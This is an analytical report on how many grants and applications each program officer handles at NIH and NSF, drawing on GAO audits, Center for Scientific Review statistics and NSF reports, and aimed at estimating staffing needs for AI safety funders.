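# Grant Workloads per Program Officer at NIH, NSF and Large Foundations, and What They Imply for AI Safety Funding

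## What program officers do and how their workload is counted

A program officer works for a funder, recommending which grants to make in a field and following the funded work afterwards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research, calls them program officials. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of science and engineering, calls them program officers or program directors. Large private foundations such as Gates and Wellcome also employ them. Funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, usually call them grantmakers.

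A donor who wants to spend more on AI safety has to know roughly how many program officers the money will need. Older funders have faced the same problem for decades, but their ratios of grants to staff are hard to compare. Two people with the same title may do rather different jobs, and published ratios often differ in what they count as workload and which staff they include. It therefore helps to follow one grant from start to finish before calculating any ratios.

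### One grant, from application to closeout

Program officials at NIH start work before anyone applies for a grant. Their duties include developing research initiatives, writing funding notices and advising applicants, though NIH warns applicants that officials' time is limited. An official can tell a scientist whether a project's aims fit the mission of one of NIH's institutes, but may not edit those aims, advise on experimental design or steer the application towards a particular review panel.

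After an application arrives, staff other than the program officer handle the next steps. Receipt and referral staff assign it to an institute and a review group. A scientific review officer then recruits outside scientists, assigns applications to them, manages conflicts of interest, runs the review meeting and prepares the written summary of the reviews. Program officers attend these meetings, according to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

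Program staff's judgement counts most once an application comes back to them with its reviews. They discuss the applications and draw up a funding plan, and the institute's director makes the final decision (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026, *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives on Implementing the NIH Unified Funding Strategy*). An advisory council provides a second level of review. Since January 2026, institutes may no longer use a payline, a cutoff in review scores that decides which applications get money. NIH (2025) wants them to weigh the reviews in full. This probably means more work per application for program staff, since a cutoff settles many cases automatically. It is hard to guess how much more, because several institutes had already given up paylines.

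At NIH, only the grants management officer can commit money to a grant. That officer also checks the application against the rules and negotiates the award. A grants management specialist handles the grant day to day. During the research, the program official reads the progress reports and may join site visits, while grants management staff decide on requests to change the terms.

After a grant ends, the recipient has 120 days to submit a final financial report, a final progress report and a statement of inventions. NIH's *Closeout* says the agency will close the award unilaterally if any of these are still missing after a year. NCI's *Grant Closeout* says that both grants management staff and program directors at the National Cancer Institute review the final documents. A grant can therefore take up staff time for months after it has dropped out of a count of active awards.

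NSF's process is similar to NIH's but involves fewer people. The program officer checks that the proposal is complete, finds outside reviewers, reads their reviews and recommends to the division director whether to fund it. NSF has no separate scientific review officer, so the program officer does that job too, and may also discuss the budget with the applicant. If the division approves the proposal, it goes to a Grants and Agreements Officer, the only person who can commit NSF's funds. The officer's office generally decides within 30 days, and it later amends the award if NSF agrees to change the project's scope. Sixty active grants at NSF are therefore a different workload from sixty at NIH, even if the grants are similar in size and difficulty.

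NSF officers rely on many outside experts. NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024) puts the number of scientists and engineers who advise the agency at about 50,000 a year. In December 2025 an NSF staff memo, which the University of Utah posted as *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process* (2025), cut the minimum number of reviews per full proposal from three to two and let a review by an NSF employee count as one of the two if the search for outside reviewers fails. It also told officers to keep most panel summaries to five sentences and allowed them to recommend some awards without any panel discussion. The memo attributed the changes to a smaller workforce and a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. An officer who handles more proposals under these rules hasn't necessarily become faster, because each proposal now gets less review.

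A presidential order of August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, requires senior appointees or their designees to discuss applications with review panels or program offices before awards are made. Senior appointees must also review the awards each year. They may treat peer review as advice but may not routinely defer to it. Workload figures from before the order don't reflect this added layer of review.

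No federal rule obliges a private foundation to send proposals to outside reviewers or hold an open competition. Typically its program officer finds or invites the applicant, judges the proposal (perhaps after calling a few experts) and writes the recommendation. A director, the president or the board then approves it, depending on the size of the grant. The program officer often does by phone, over months, the work that a review officer and a panel do for the NIH official, though some foundations run large expert committees and so work more like the agencies. Grants management staff check the recipient's legal status, draw up the agreement and release the payments. When a private foundation gives to an organisation that isn't a public charity, US tax law generally requires it to look into the recipient beforehand, sign a written agreement and collect reports on how the money was spent.

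Without formal review, a foundation officer's job can look lighter than it is. If an officer turns away forty ideas in conversation and invites five proposals, the records include only those five. They leave out even more work when the officer also designs the project and looks for someone to run it, as some AI safety grantmakers do.

### The formulas

Funders publish most workload figures as one of three ratios. One full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time for a year, so two half-time officers count as one FTE.

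- Caseload = active awards ÷ program officer FTE
- Decision load = applications handled in a year ÷ program officer FTE
- Dollar load = dollars awarded or paid in a year ÷ FTE of the staff counted

Caseload measures the work of managing existing grants, and decision load measures the work of choosing new ones. An officer running a new programme has hundreds of applications to review but no grants to monitor yet, while one closing a programme has grants to monitor but no new applications. Donors want to know the dollar load, but it doesn't measure either kind of work directly, since a $5 million grant doesn't take ten times as much reading as a $500,000 one.

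Active awards are easy to confuse with new awards. An active award is any grant still running, whatever year the funder approved it. If a funder makes the same number of grants every year, its active awards equal its new awards per year times the length of a grant in years. Caseload is the number of active awards per staff member, so with four-year grants, dividing a year's new awards by the number of staff gives only a quarter of the caseload.

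Outside reviewers need a conversion, because funders count them in heads and each head gives only a few days a year. The useful quantity is their labour:

- Reviewer FTE = reviews × hours per review ÷ working hours in a year

Hours per review is the least certain number in this calculation. It should include reviewers' time in panel meetings as well as their reading time, and doubling it doubles the answer.

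### An invented officer

Suppose one full-time officer makes 15 new awards a year, each paying $0.5 million a year for four years, or $2 million in total. After four years, the officer manages 60 active awards. The funder then commits 15 × $2 million = $30 million a year and pays out 60 × $0.5 million = $30 million a year. Either figure can be used as long as the number, size and length of new awards stay the same.

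Now suppose the funder doubles new awards to 30 a year and hires nobody. Commitments rise to $60 million at once, but payments that year reach only $37.5 million (75 active awards × $0.5 million), because 45 of the active awards were made before the increase.

| Year | New awards | Active awards | Committed | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 15 | 60 | $30M | $30M |
| First year | 30 | 75 | $60M | $37.5M |
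| Second year | 30 | 90 | $60M | $45M |
| Third year | 30 | 105 | $60M | $52.5M |
| Fourth year | 30 | 120 | $60M | $60M |

Counting commitments therefore makes a fast-growing funder look more productive per head for as long as the growth lasts. If new awards doubled every year, the funder would keep committing about 2.1 times what it paid out. The commitments also show up before most of the monitoring work does. The officer's caseload is up by a quarter in the first year and has doubled by the fourth, and only then is it possible to see whether one person can look after that many grants. For a shrinking funder, counting commitments understates the work. An officer who makes no new awards has a dollar load of zero by that measure, while still looking after 45 grants and $22.5 million of payments.

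The dollars a government agency reports as awarded in a year may not be the full value of its grants. With a standard grant, NSF agrees at the outset to a set level of support for the whole period. With a continuing grant, it agrees to support an initial period, usually a year, and says it intends to provide more if funds are available and the results justify it. Most NSF awards also reimburse costs, so NSF pays out the money later, as the recipient spends. Under the December 2025 memo, officers are to prefer standard grants where they have the choice, to reduce commitments in later years.

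The invented officer's case shows how much such a switch can change a workload ratio. Suppose all 60 awards are continuing grants and the budget stays at $30 million. In the year of the switch, the 45 older awards still need $22.5 million. The remaining $7.5 million pays for fewer than four new grants at $2 million each, down from 15. Applications keep arriving at the old rate, so the officer reads as much as before, but the workload would appear to have fallen by three quarters if it were measured by new awards per officer.

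### What moves a ratio most

Most of the spread between published ratios probably comes from which staff are counted, which dollars are counted, and whether outside reviewers are included. To see how large the effect is, suppose the same officer works with a grants management specialist who spends half of each week on these awards. Before the increase, 75 applications come in each year, and each gets three reviews of four hours. With a working year of 1,800 hours, the reviewers' labour is 75 × 3 × 4 ÷ 1,800 = 0.5 FTE. The four hours and the 1,800 hours are assumptions chosen to make the division easy. If applications double along with new awards, the reviewers' labour rises to 1.0 FTE.

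In that first year of growth, the funder committed $60 million and paid out $37.5 million per program officer. Payments come to $25 million per FTE if the half-time specialist is counted as staff, and $15 million if the reviewers are counted too. All four figures describe the same grants in the same year, and any of them could appear in an annual report as dollars per head. The figure that includes the reviewers was also $15 million before the increase, so by that count the funder's growth did not raise productivity.

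Whether to count reviewers and grants staff depends on how the figure will be used. A funder that already has both and is considering hiring one more officer can reasonably leave them out. A new AI safety funder that has neither needs to count them, because if it copies the $60 million figure, it will have to find other people to do their work or go without it.

Dividing awards by the number of program officers understates their grant workload, because officers spend part of their time on other work. NIAID's officers, for example, also assess research needs in their field and provide scientific expertise to other federal agencies. If that other work took a fifth of an officer's week, 60 awards per officer would be 75 per FTE of grant work.

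## NIH: agency records of awards, staff and reviewers

The most complete count of NIH's grant workload comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Monitoring of External Research Can Be Improved* (2025) compares staffing figures obtained from NIH with the awards in NIH's public funding database for fiscal years 2014 to 2023. (A US fiscal year starts in October and is named after the year in which it ends.) The figures cover 24 institutes and centres and the NIH director's office, but exclude research contracts, which never made up more than about 2% of the money.

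### Awards and dollars per officer

In 2014, NIH funded about 50,000 awards and had about 1,800 full-time equivalents (FTEs) of program officers and grants management staff combined. By 2023, awards had grown by 29% to nearly 65,000, and staff by 20% to about 2,200. NIH awarded $35.7 billion in 2023, and there were about 30 awards and $16 million per FTE across both groups of staff.

The figure of 30 awards per staff member understates a program officer's workload, because almost a quarter of those staff work on budgets and compliance. GAO also published separate counts for the two groups. Counting only program officers, there were 38.5 awards and $21 million per program officer in 2023.

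| Fiscal year | Awards | Program officers (FTE) | Grants management staff (FTE) | Awards per program officer | Awards per grants management FTE | Dollars per program officer (2023 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 50,296 | 1,407 | 415 | 35.7 | 121 | $19.7M |
| 2017 | 53,524 | 1,488 | 404 | 36.0 | 132 | $19.9M |
| 2020 | 61,426 | 1,616 | 410 | 38.0 | 150 | $22.7M |
| 2023 | 64,946 | 1,686 | 497 | 38.5 | 131 | $21.2M |

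Program officers' caseload rose only 8% in nine years. Adjusted for inflation, the average award was about $550,000 at both the start and end of that period, so the dollars they handled also rose by about 8%. NIH added no grants management staff between 2014 and 2020, while awards rose by 22%, and then added 87 over the next three years.

The dollar amounts in the database are what NIH authorised for each award's current budget period, which usually lasts twelve months. The most common type of grant runs for four to five years, so at $550,000 a year it would total $2.2 million to $2.75 million. Comparing NIH's $21 million per officer with a foundation's commitments would therefore mean comparing one year of funding with several.

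The award count also slightly understates the number of active awards, because it includes only those that received money during the year. It leaves out grants running on leftover funds after their planned end, grants that NIH paid in full at the start, and finished grants whose final reports are still due. Program officers have work to do on all of these, so the true caseload in 2023 was probably a little over 40, though the audit doesn't give a figure for the missing grants.

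### Why NIH could only estimate its program officers

NIH gave GAO actual staffing levels for grants management but only estimates for program officers. Many program officers have the title health science administrator, which NIH also gives to people who do other work, so a search of personnel records by title can't identify the officers. GAO compared NIH's first figures with the funding database and asked about the differences, and NIH sent revised figures. NIH said it was working on more consistent titles.

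GAO judged the data reliable enough to describe trends in staffing, which is a weaker claim than saying the 2023 figure of 1,686 is right. If the real number were 10% higher, caseload would be 35, and if it were 10% lower, 43. The same percentage error every year would not change the trend, so the finding that caseload rose slowly is more reliable than any single year's level.

Officers have other duties, so their caseload per FTE of grant work must be higher than 38.5, but NIH doesn't seem to have published a breakdown of their time.

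### Differences between institutes

Awards per staff member vary widely around the NIH average from one institute to another. GAO published award and staff counts for each of the 24 institutes, but its staff counts combine program officers with grants management staff. The table shows nine institutes, including those with the highest and lowest ratios in 2023.

| Institute or centre | Awards, 2023 | Combined staff (FTE), 2023 | Awards per FTE, 2014 | Awards per FTE, 2023 |
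|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Medical Sciences | 7,895 | 119 | 63 | 66 |
| Eye | 1,744 | 33 | 56 | 53 |
| Aging | 4,928 | 127 | 32 | 39 |
| Neurological Disorders and Stroke | 4,877 | 137 | 48 | 36 |
| Heart, Lung, and Blood | 6,167 | 198 | 25 | 31 |
| Cancer | 8,531 | 346 | 21 | 25 |
| Allergy and Infectious Diseases | 6,424 | 265 | 19 | 24 |
| Minority Health and Health Disparities | 786 | 35 | 15 | 22 |
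| Advancing Translational Sciences | 418 | 53 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

GAO looked closely at three institutes. At the National Cancer Institute, awards grew by about 20% while staff grew by 1.5%, or five people, and officials weren't aware of any deliberate decision about this. At the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities, awards more than doubled and staff grew by 52%, mostly through program officers who arrived in 2022 and 2023. The National Institute on Aging had the fastest growth, with 129% more awards and about 90% more staff. Its officials described the expansion as planned, with an emphasis on recruitment and training.

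The ratios of awards to staff don't quite support GAO's presentation of Aging as the institute whose staffing kept up and of Cancer and Minority Health as the ones that fell behind. Awards per FTE rose by 21% at Aging, where awards grew by 129% and staff by 90%, and by 18% at Cancer. Cancer also started from a much lower ratio, and after nine years of almost no hiring, its staff still had about a third fewer awards each than Aging's. Minority Health had the steepest rise of the three, at 47%, but it too ended below the NIH average.

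Hiring decisions are a much weaker explanation for the range across all 24 institutes, from about 8 awards per FTE to 66. The kind of grant probably matters most. General Medical Sciences mainly supports individual scientists' laboratories, while Advancing Translational Sciences pays for large research hubs at medical schools, each with many parts to oversee. The audit doesn't give dollars by institute, so we can't calculate how much narrower the range would be in dollars per FTE.

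The 24 institutes had a combined staff of 1,777 in 2014 and 2,060 in 2023, while the NIH totals were 1,822 and 2,183. The difference, which should be the director's office, grew from 45 to 123. GAO left that office out of its comparison of institutes because it doesn't directly manage grants. Among the institutes alone, awards per combined FTE rose from 28 to 31, or 11%, compared with 8% using the agency-wide totals.

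### Individual portfolios

An institute's average can hide large differences in workload between its program officials. In principle, anyone can measure these differences, because RePORTER, NIH's public search tool for funded projects, names the program official on each award. Nobody appears to have published a count of awards per official. GAO may have come closest when it checked NIH's staffing figures against RePORTER, but it didn't publish portfolio sizes.

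RePORTER lists the parts of a large centre grant as separate subprojects, so a program officer with three such grants could seem to have thirty. Branch chiefs may keep a handful of awards while spending most of the week supervising, which would lower the average number of awards per officer. Portfolios also change hands when someone leaves. Counting only parent awards on a single date and reporting the median for each institute would avoid most of these problems, but it wouldn't show which officers work part time.

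Even without that count, the institute figures allow a rough estimate of awards per program officer. General Medical Sciences had 66 awards for every FTE of program and grants management staff together, so its program officers alone must have averaged more than 66. If they made up 77% of its combined staff, as they did across NIH, the average would be about 86. The same assumption gives 32 at Cancer and 10 at Advancing Translational Sciences. A load of 80 awards, which may be ordinary at General Medical Sciences, would therefore be far too heavy at some other institutes.

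### What officers do for each award

With close to 40 awards each, program officers do much of their monitoring through a yearly check. For every award, they read the scientific progress report and fill in an electronic checklist, which varies by institute. According to GAO, the checklist covers whether progress is satisfactory, whether the recipient has an acceptable plan for dealing with delays, and whether the project's main goals have changed. Grants management staff complete their own checklist for each award, covering spending and overlap with other funding. Program officers can rely on reviewers' earlier examination of the science, which helps make such a caseload manageable.

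As of August 2024, NIH award recipients owed 959 final progress reports, only about 0.2% of the reports due over the previous ten years. In 656 of these cases, the project had ended more than a year earlier and NIH still hadn't closed the award, even though its own policy requires it to.

It is unclear whether workload explains the overdue reports. Aging and Neurological Disorders together had nearly half of them, and both have more awards per FTE than the institutes' average, but General Medical Sciences has a far heavier load and GAO doesn't single it out. Overdue reports are also a poor guide to whether officers picked good projects or noticed failing ones, and the audit didn't examine either question.

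Officials at the National Cancer Institute, the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities, and NIH's central grants policy office told the auditors that workload makes it harder to oversee existing awards. Those at the minority health institute said they are short of staff towards the end of each fiscal year, when much of the work arrives at once.

### Scientific review officers

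The counts so far exclude the staff who run the panels that score applications. The Center for Scientific Review (CSR) runs these panels for all of NIH, a job it shared until mid-2025 with review offices at 23 institutes. Byrnes (2024), in *CSR Update*, reported that CSR had about 255 scientific review officers, 19,000 reviewers, 1,200 meetings and 66,700 applications (77% of the NIH total) in fiscal 2024. About 550 of the meetings were of standing study sections, which have a fixed subject and appointed members. The rest were of special emphasis panels, which CSR assembles for a particular set of applications.

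Earlier figures show how CSR has dealt with growth. The 2012 figures come from an NIH fact sheet, and the 2017 figures come from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies.

| Fiscal year | Applications reviewed at CSR | Review officers | Reviewers | Meetings | Applications per review officer | Applications per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 56,000 | 240 | 16,000 | 1,500 | 233 | 37 |
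| 2017 | 61,000 | 247 | 18,000 | 1,600 | 247 | 38 |
| 2024 | 66,700 | 255 | 19,000 | 1,200 | 262 | 56 |

CSR took on 19% more applications with 6% more review officers. In the later years it held fewer, larger meetings. By 2024 the average review officer was handling about 260 applications a year, recruiting and training about 75 reviewers, and screening nearly 800 written critiques.

*One Year Later* (Reed, 2026) reports that the institutes' own review offices reviewed about 23% of NIH's applications with about half of its review staff. On those figures, each person at CSR handled more than three times as many applications as each person at an institute. Reed, CSR's acting director, gives this difference as a reason for NIH's decision in March 2025 to move all review into CSR, and attributes most of the savings since then to economies of scale.

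27 UNIHTED, a group of anonymous current and former NIH staff, disputes this comparison in *The Quiet Attack On Science*. It argues that application counts are misleading because the institutes reviewed harder applications, including those for large centres with many components, which take more staff time. It also puts the institutes' share of review staff at 45%, which would lower the ratio to about 2.7. The group is hardly neutral, but it seems to be right about the harder applications. By Reed's own account, CSR concentrated on standard research grants, fellowships and small business applications, while the institutes handled most training and multicomponent ones. Scale presumably explains some of the gap too, since several institutes ran a review office for fewer than 300 applications a year. NIH would have to publish staff time by type of application to separate the two effects.

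Reed (2026) reports in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* that after the merger, CSR had 465 review officers and about 30,000 more applications a year. Adding those to the 2024 figure gives roughly 97,000 applications, or 208 per review officer. The 30,000 is more than the institutes' 23% share would suggest, since that share would have been only about 20,000 applications in 2024. Some of the difference may be growth, and some may be loan repayment applications or contract proposals that only one figure includes. The higher total looks closer to current volume, because NIH has three review rounds a year and one round in early 2026 had 33,600 applications.

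27 UNIHTED reports that the workload of the remaining review staff has gone up, even though the average of 208 applications is lower than CSR's old 262. Both could be true, because CSR absorbed about 250 people from the institutes, where the load had been roughly 80 applications each. For many of those people, the new average would be more than double their old load.

### Reviewers' time

NIH (2026) counts more than 31,000 outside reviewers in fiscal 2025, but some give much more time than others. In 2024, NIH's Center for Scientific Review (CSR) had about 3,500 appointed members, who typically attend three meetings a year. Most other reviewers attend much less often. Byrnes found that most of all CSR reviewers, appointed or not, had served at five or fewer meetings in twelve years.

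Critiques are a better starting point. CSR's reviewers wrote more than 200,000 in fiscal 2024, about three per application. The available measurement of how long each one takes is old. A 2000 survey of CSR's review groups, described in an NIH history of the centre, found that reviewers spent an average of 30 hours preparing six written critiques, or five hours each. They spent another 8 hours on two or three applications for which they were only readers.

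Reviewers also attend meetings. The 567 meetings that CSR rescheduled after the 2025 government shutdown involved 18,900 reviewers, or 33 per meeting. If the 1,200 meetings in 2024 were about the same size, reviewers made about 40,000 appearances that year. That would mean five critiques per appearance, close to the six in the old survey, which suggests that the figures are consistent.

The conversion to full-time equivalents, with a working year of 1,800 hours, then goes as follows:

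- Critiques: 200,000 × 5 hours = 1 million hours
- Meetings: 40,000 appearances × 8 hours = 320,000 hours for one-day meetings, or 640,000 for two-day meetings
- Total for CSR: 1.32 to 1.64 million hours ÷ 1,800 = 730 to 910 FTE
- Total for NIH: 730 to 910 ÷ 0.77 = roughly 950 to 1,180 FTE

The last step assumes that applications reviewed by the institutes took as much reviewer time as those reviewed by CSR. If the institutes did have the harder cases, the total is too low. The calculation also leaves out the hours that people in the 2000 survey spent as readers, because it isn't clear how common that role still is.

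The estimate of five hours per critique is the weakest figure. Since that survey, NIH has changed what it asks reviewers to assess, most recently by grouping five criteria into three broader factors. 27 UNIHTED say that reviewers put in "dozens of hours" before each meeting, which is consistent with five critiques at five hours each. The NIH total would be about 660 FTE with three-hour critiques and one-day meetings, and about 1,600 with eight-hour critiques and two-day meetings. Even the lower total exceeds the number of grants management staff.

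Reviewers have probably spent less time on reviews since the shutdown. To clear the backlog, CSR had panels discuss about a third of applications instead of half, and cut meetings to a single day for panels with up to 90 applications. 27 UNIHTED expect discussion of about half to resume in fiscal 2027. Shorter meetings can save only a limited amount of time because written critiques take up most of the hours.

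### Dollars per head with everyone counted

The table uses these estimates to show how much of NIH's dollar load depends on people other than the program officer. CSR's 255 review officers were about half of the agency's review staff in 2024, so the total was roughly 500. The table adds these review staff and the outside reviewers to the 2023 staff, and divides the $35.7 billion that NIH awarded that year by each total. Combining 2023 and 2024 figures makes little difference here.

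| Who is in the count | FTE | Dollars per FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Program officers | 1,686 | $21.2M |
| With grants management staff | 2,183 | $16.3M |
| With scientific review officers | about 2,680 | $13.3M |
| With outside reviewers | about 3,630 to 3,860 | $9.2M to $9.8M |

For every program officer, there are about 0.3 FTE of grants management staff, 0.3 of review officers and 0.6 to 0.7 of outside reviewers, or a little more than one full-time person in total. The last row still excludes CSR's support staff, the institutes' directors and advisory councils, and three central offices with 85 FTE between them that handle grants policy, audits and allegations of misconduct.

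NIH gets its reviewers' labour nearly free. 27 UNIHTED give the honorarium as $200 per meeting day, which would total about $10 million a year if meetings lasted one day. They say drug companies might pay a consultant $500 to $1,000 an hour for similar work. At $500, the roughly 1.7 million hours in the lower estimate would cost NIH about $860 million. That rate is high for reading grant applications, but even $100 an hour would come to $170 million. FASEB put the cost of NIH peer review at about $2,000 per application in 2017, and a funder paying reviewers market rates couldn't expect to match that.

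NIH had about 86,600 applications in 2024, or about 51 for each of its 1,686 program officers. With the same number of officers and 97,000 applications, which may be nearer the current volume, the figure would be 58. Officers can handle that many because peer review gives them about three expert critiques and usually a score for each application, and because most of the unpromising ones need little further thought. Under the emergency rules that CSR used for all three review rounds of 2026, institutes considered only the top two thirds of applications for funding.

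### Awards since 2024

The number of awards has fallen since the audit, while grant spending has stayed about the same. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), counts roughly 64,000 awards in fiscal 2024, just under 58,500 in 2025 and about 56,600 in 2026. NIH (2026) reports grant spending of $35.3 billion for 2025, and AAMC reports $35.2 billion for 2026. The average award therefore grew from about $550,000 in 2023 to about $620,000 in 2026, before adjusting for inflation.

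Most of the 12% drop in NIH awards between 2024 and 2026 came from continuations of existing grants, which fell from about 48,000 to about 41,000. Competitive awards, meaning new grants and renewals that had to compete for money, fell 19% in 2025 but recovered to 15,680 in 2026, only 2% fewer than in 2024.

There were fewer continuations partly because NIH had made fewer competitive awards the year before, and partly because it paid more grants in full at the outset. AAMC estimates that NIH paid 10% of its competitive research project grants this way in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 22% in 2026. The database counts these grants only in their first year, although an officer still has to monitor them after that. So some of the 7,000 missing continuations are still in an officer's caseload, but AAMC doesn't report how many.

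According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*, NIH's parent department had terminated 1,392 NIH awards as of April 2026, with $539 million unspent. NIH later reinstated many of the grants it had cancelled or paused. Terminations were rare before 2025, and a Supreme Court dissent put the number at fewer than six in 13 years.

The number of competitive awards provides a check on the 2023 caseload. NIH made about 16,000 in 2024, which, divided among 1,686 program officers, is between nine and ten new awards per officer per year. Dividing the 64,000 total awards by 16,000 gives an average life of four years, consistent with the typical grant length of four to five years.

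Annual figures also don't show when in the year the work arrives. In fiscal year 2025, NIH made nearly 7,700 of its roughly 13,000 competitive awards in the last three months. Fiscal year 2026 started with a shutdown, and NIH awarded $6.6 billion that August, almost a fifth of the year's total. An officer whose average caseload looks manageable may have been overloaded in the summer.

NIH's 2026 caseload can't be calculated because the current number of program officers isn't available. In March 2025, GAO asked NIH how the new administration's hiring freeze and planned layoffs had affected its oversight staff, and NIH replied that it couldn't provide the information in time. With 56,600 awards, NIH would need about 1,470 program officers to keep the ratio at its 2023 level of 38.5 funded awards per officer. That is 13% fewer officers than it had in 2023, so a larger loss would raise the ratio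 above its 2023 level even though the number of awards has fallen.

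## NSF: agency records of proposals, awards and reviewers

NIH divides the work of choosing grants between about 1,700 program officers and about 500 review officers. At NSF, one person does both jobs, so NSF is a better comparison for a funder too small to have its own review office. NSF's *Report to the National Science Board* (2017) gives the most detailed account of officers' workload, but it covers fiscal 2016, and NSF has since lost staff, loosened its review rules and received fewer proposals.

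### From proposal to recommendation

An NSF officer first decides how much outside review a proposal needs. About 5% of proposals get none, mainly those for small workshops, urgent projects and early exploratory work. NSF staff judge these proposals themselves, much as foundation staff do.

For the rest, the officer picks reviewers using personal knowledge of the field, the proposal's references, citation databases and sometimes the applicant's suggestions. Most proposals go to a panel, which meets to discuss a batch. A few go only to ad hoc reviewers, who send in written reviews without meeting, and about a quarter go to both.

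Finding ad hoc reviewers is a lot of work. In fiscal 2016, NSF sent out 61,882 formal requests for ad hoc reviews, or about 122 per officer, and reviewers accepted 68% of them. The real acceptance rate was lower, since officers often ask informally first and NSF doesn't usually record those refusals.

A panel saves a program officer much of the effort of recruiting reviewers. The average panel in 2016 had about nine members and covered 27 proposals. At the usual 3.8 ad hoc reviews per proposal, the officer would need about 100 reviews, or about 150 requests at a 68% acceptance rate. Panels also seem to be faster. NSF decided 80% of panel-only proposals within six months, compared with 61% of proposals that had only ad hoc reviews, although the lack of deadlines in many ad hoc programmes may partly explain the gap.

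Once the reviews are in, the officer recommends which proposals to fund, considering the reviewers' scores, the balance of the portfolio, other sources of funding, and whether a risky idea deserves a small award to test it. After the division director has reviewed them, the largest awards also go to a Director's Review Board, and a handful go to the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies. The National Science Board authorised seven items in fiscal 2016, when NSF made almost 12,000 awards.

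Program officers recommend declining most proposals. NSF turned down about 37,400 that year, or 74 per officer. Each applicant receives the reviews, any panel summary and a note on the context of the competition, and the officer is supposed to write or call if these don't explain the decision. Formal challenges are rare. NSF received 25 requests for reconsideration in 2016 and upheld the original decision in every case.

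Many declined proposals scored at least as high as the average funded one. Together they had asked for about $1.63 billion, or $3.2 million per officer. The officers had already read these proposals, so with a bigger budget they could have funded many of them with little extra work at the decision stage. The amount an NSF officer awards therefore depends partly on how much Congress provides, and a low amount doesn't show that the officer couldn't handle more.

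In 2009, a stimulus law gave NSF an extra $3 billion, most of which it committed that year. Awards rose by 31%, from 11,149 to 14,595, while the number of proposals rose by less than 2%. Most of the monitoring of those awards came later.

### Officers on loan from universities

Nearly half of NSF's program officers in 2016 were temporary. Many were academics on loan from a university, whom NSF calls rotators. The largest group came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and other institutions. NSF supports these officers through a grant to their home institution. A smaller group, the Visiting Scientists, Engineers and Educators, come on loan for up to three years.

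| Type of program officer, end of fiscal 2016 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 265 | 52% |
| On loan under the IPA | 139 | 28% |
| Other temporary staff | 63 | 13% |
| Visiting Scientists, Engineers and Educators | 39 | 8% |
| Total | 506 | 100% |

Rotators bring recent research experience, which presumably helps them find reviewers and judge new ideas. But new officers must take two courses on merit review within 90 days, and NSF encourages them to take more in their first year. If both kinds of borrowed officer stayed for three years on average, NSF would have to replace about 59 of them a year, or 12% of all its officers. Anyone who leaves after three years also hands active grants to a successor who didn't choose those grants. A count of officers overstates NSF's capacity because it treats someone in their first month the same as someone with ten years' experience.

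Borrowing staff from the institutions that apply for grants also creates conflicts of interest. All program officers get training on these every year. For the more senior role of assistant director, NSF's *FY2024 Agency Financial Report* has an appendix on awards to the home institutions of those on loan under the IPA.

NSF may now have far fewer temporary program officers than the 241 it had in 2016. In a 2025 staff memo on restructuring, it planned to identify about 70 temporary positions needed for presidential priorities such as AI and biotechnology, as well as rotators in key leadership posts. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the 70 positions could include other jobs, but the drop is probably large.

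### Proposals per officer in 2015 and 2016

The 2017 report gives exact officer numbers for two years. Dividing proposals and awards by those numbers gives the following ratios.

| | Fiscal 2015 | Fiscal 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Full proposals | 49,620 | 49,285 |
| Preliminary proposals | 4,251 | 4,584 |
| New awards | 12,007 | 11,877 |
| Program officers | 496 | 506 |
| Full proposals per officer | 100 | 97 |
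| Full and preliminary proposals per officer | 109 | 106 |
| New awards per officer | 24 | 23 |

Some programmes ask for a short preliminary proposal before the full one. Preliminary proposals take less work, so the lower ratio is the safer measure of decision load.

According to NSF, the number of full and preliminary proposals per officer was "relatively stable" from 2011 to 2016. NSF handled about 52,500 proposals of both kinds in 2011, so at the 2016 ratio it would have had about 490 officers then. Both proposals and officers therefore changed little over those five years. Before that, the combined number of proposals had risen 32%, from about 44,200 in 2006 to 58,400 in 2010.

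These ratios understate the load on the officers who handle proposals. NSF says that some people on its list of program officers don't process any, but not how many. If it were one in ten, the 2016 figure would be 108 full proposals per officer instead of 97. Officers also spent a growing share of their time on other work, such as coordinating programmes that cross departments, reporting, outreach and mentoring new staff. NSF also counts people at the end of the year rather than full-time equivalents.

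In 2024, NIH had about 40 applications for each program or review officer. NSF officers do both jobs, and in 2016 NSF had more than twice as many proposals per officer. The figures don't show whether NSF officers work faster, do less on each proposal or handle simpler ones.

In 2016, besides new awards, NSF made 5,023 yearly payments on continuing grants and 3,381 supplements to existing awards. Counting all three, program officers handled an average of about 40 funding actions each, 17 of which were yearly payments or supplements.

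The number of active awards per officer can only be estimated. With 23.5 new awards per officer a year and an assumed average length of three years, each officer would have about 70 active awards. If awards lasted two years, each officer would have 47, still more than the 38.5 funded awards per officer at NIH.

### An estimate for fiscal 2024

NSF evaluated about 40,000 proposals in fiscal 2024 and made 11,000 competitive awards, with an appropriation of $9.06 billion. The headline figures in NSF's financial report, which include these, don't give the number of program officers. *Merit Review Process* (Rissi 2023), NSF's statistical digest for fiscal 2021, has no section on program officers either. The table therefore uses the 2016 count and shows how the results change if the true number was 10% lower or higher.

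| Assumed program officers | Proposals per officer | New awards per officer | Appropriation per officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 455 | 88 | 24 | $19.9M |
| 506 (the 2016 count) | 79 | 22 | $17.9M |
| 557 | 72 | 20 | $16.3M |

Proposals to NSF fell by almost a fifth between 2016 and 2024. Decisions per program officer probably fell too, since NSF would have had to lose almost a fifth of its officers to keep the number at its 2016 level of 97. The National Science Board's overview in the 2021 digest attributes a substantial part of the earlier decline in proposals to departments dropping their deadlines. New awards per officer barely changed because NSF funded a larger share of the proposals it received.

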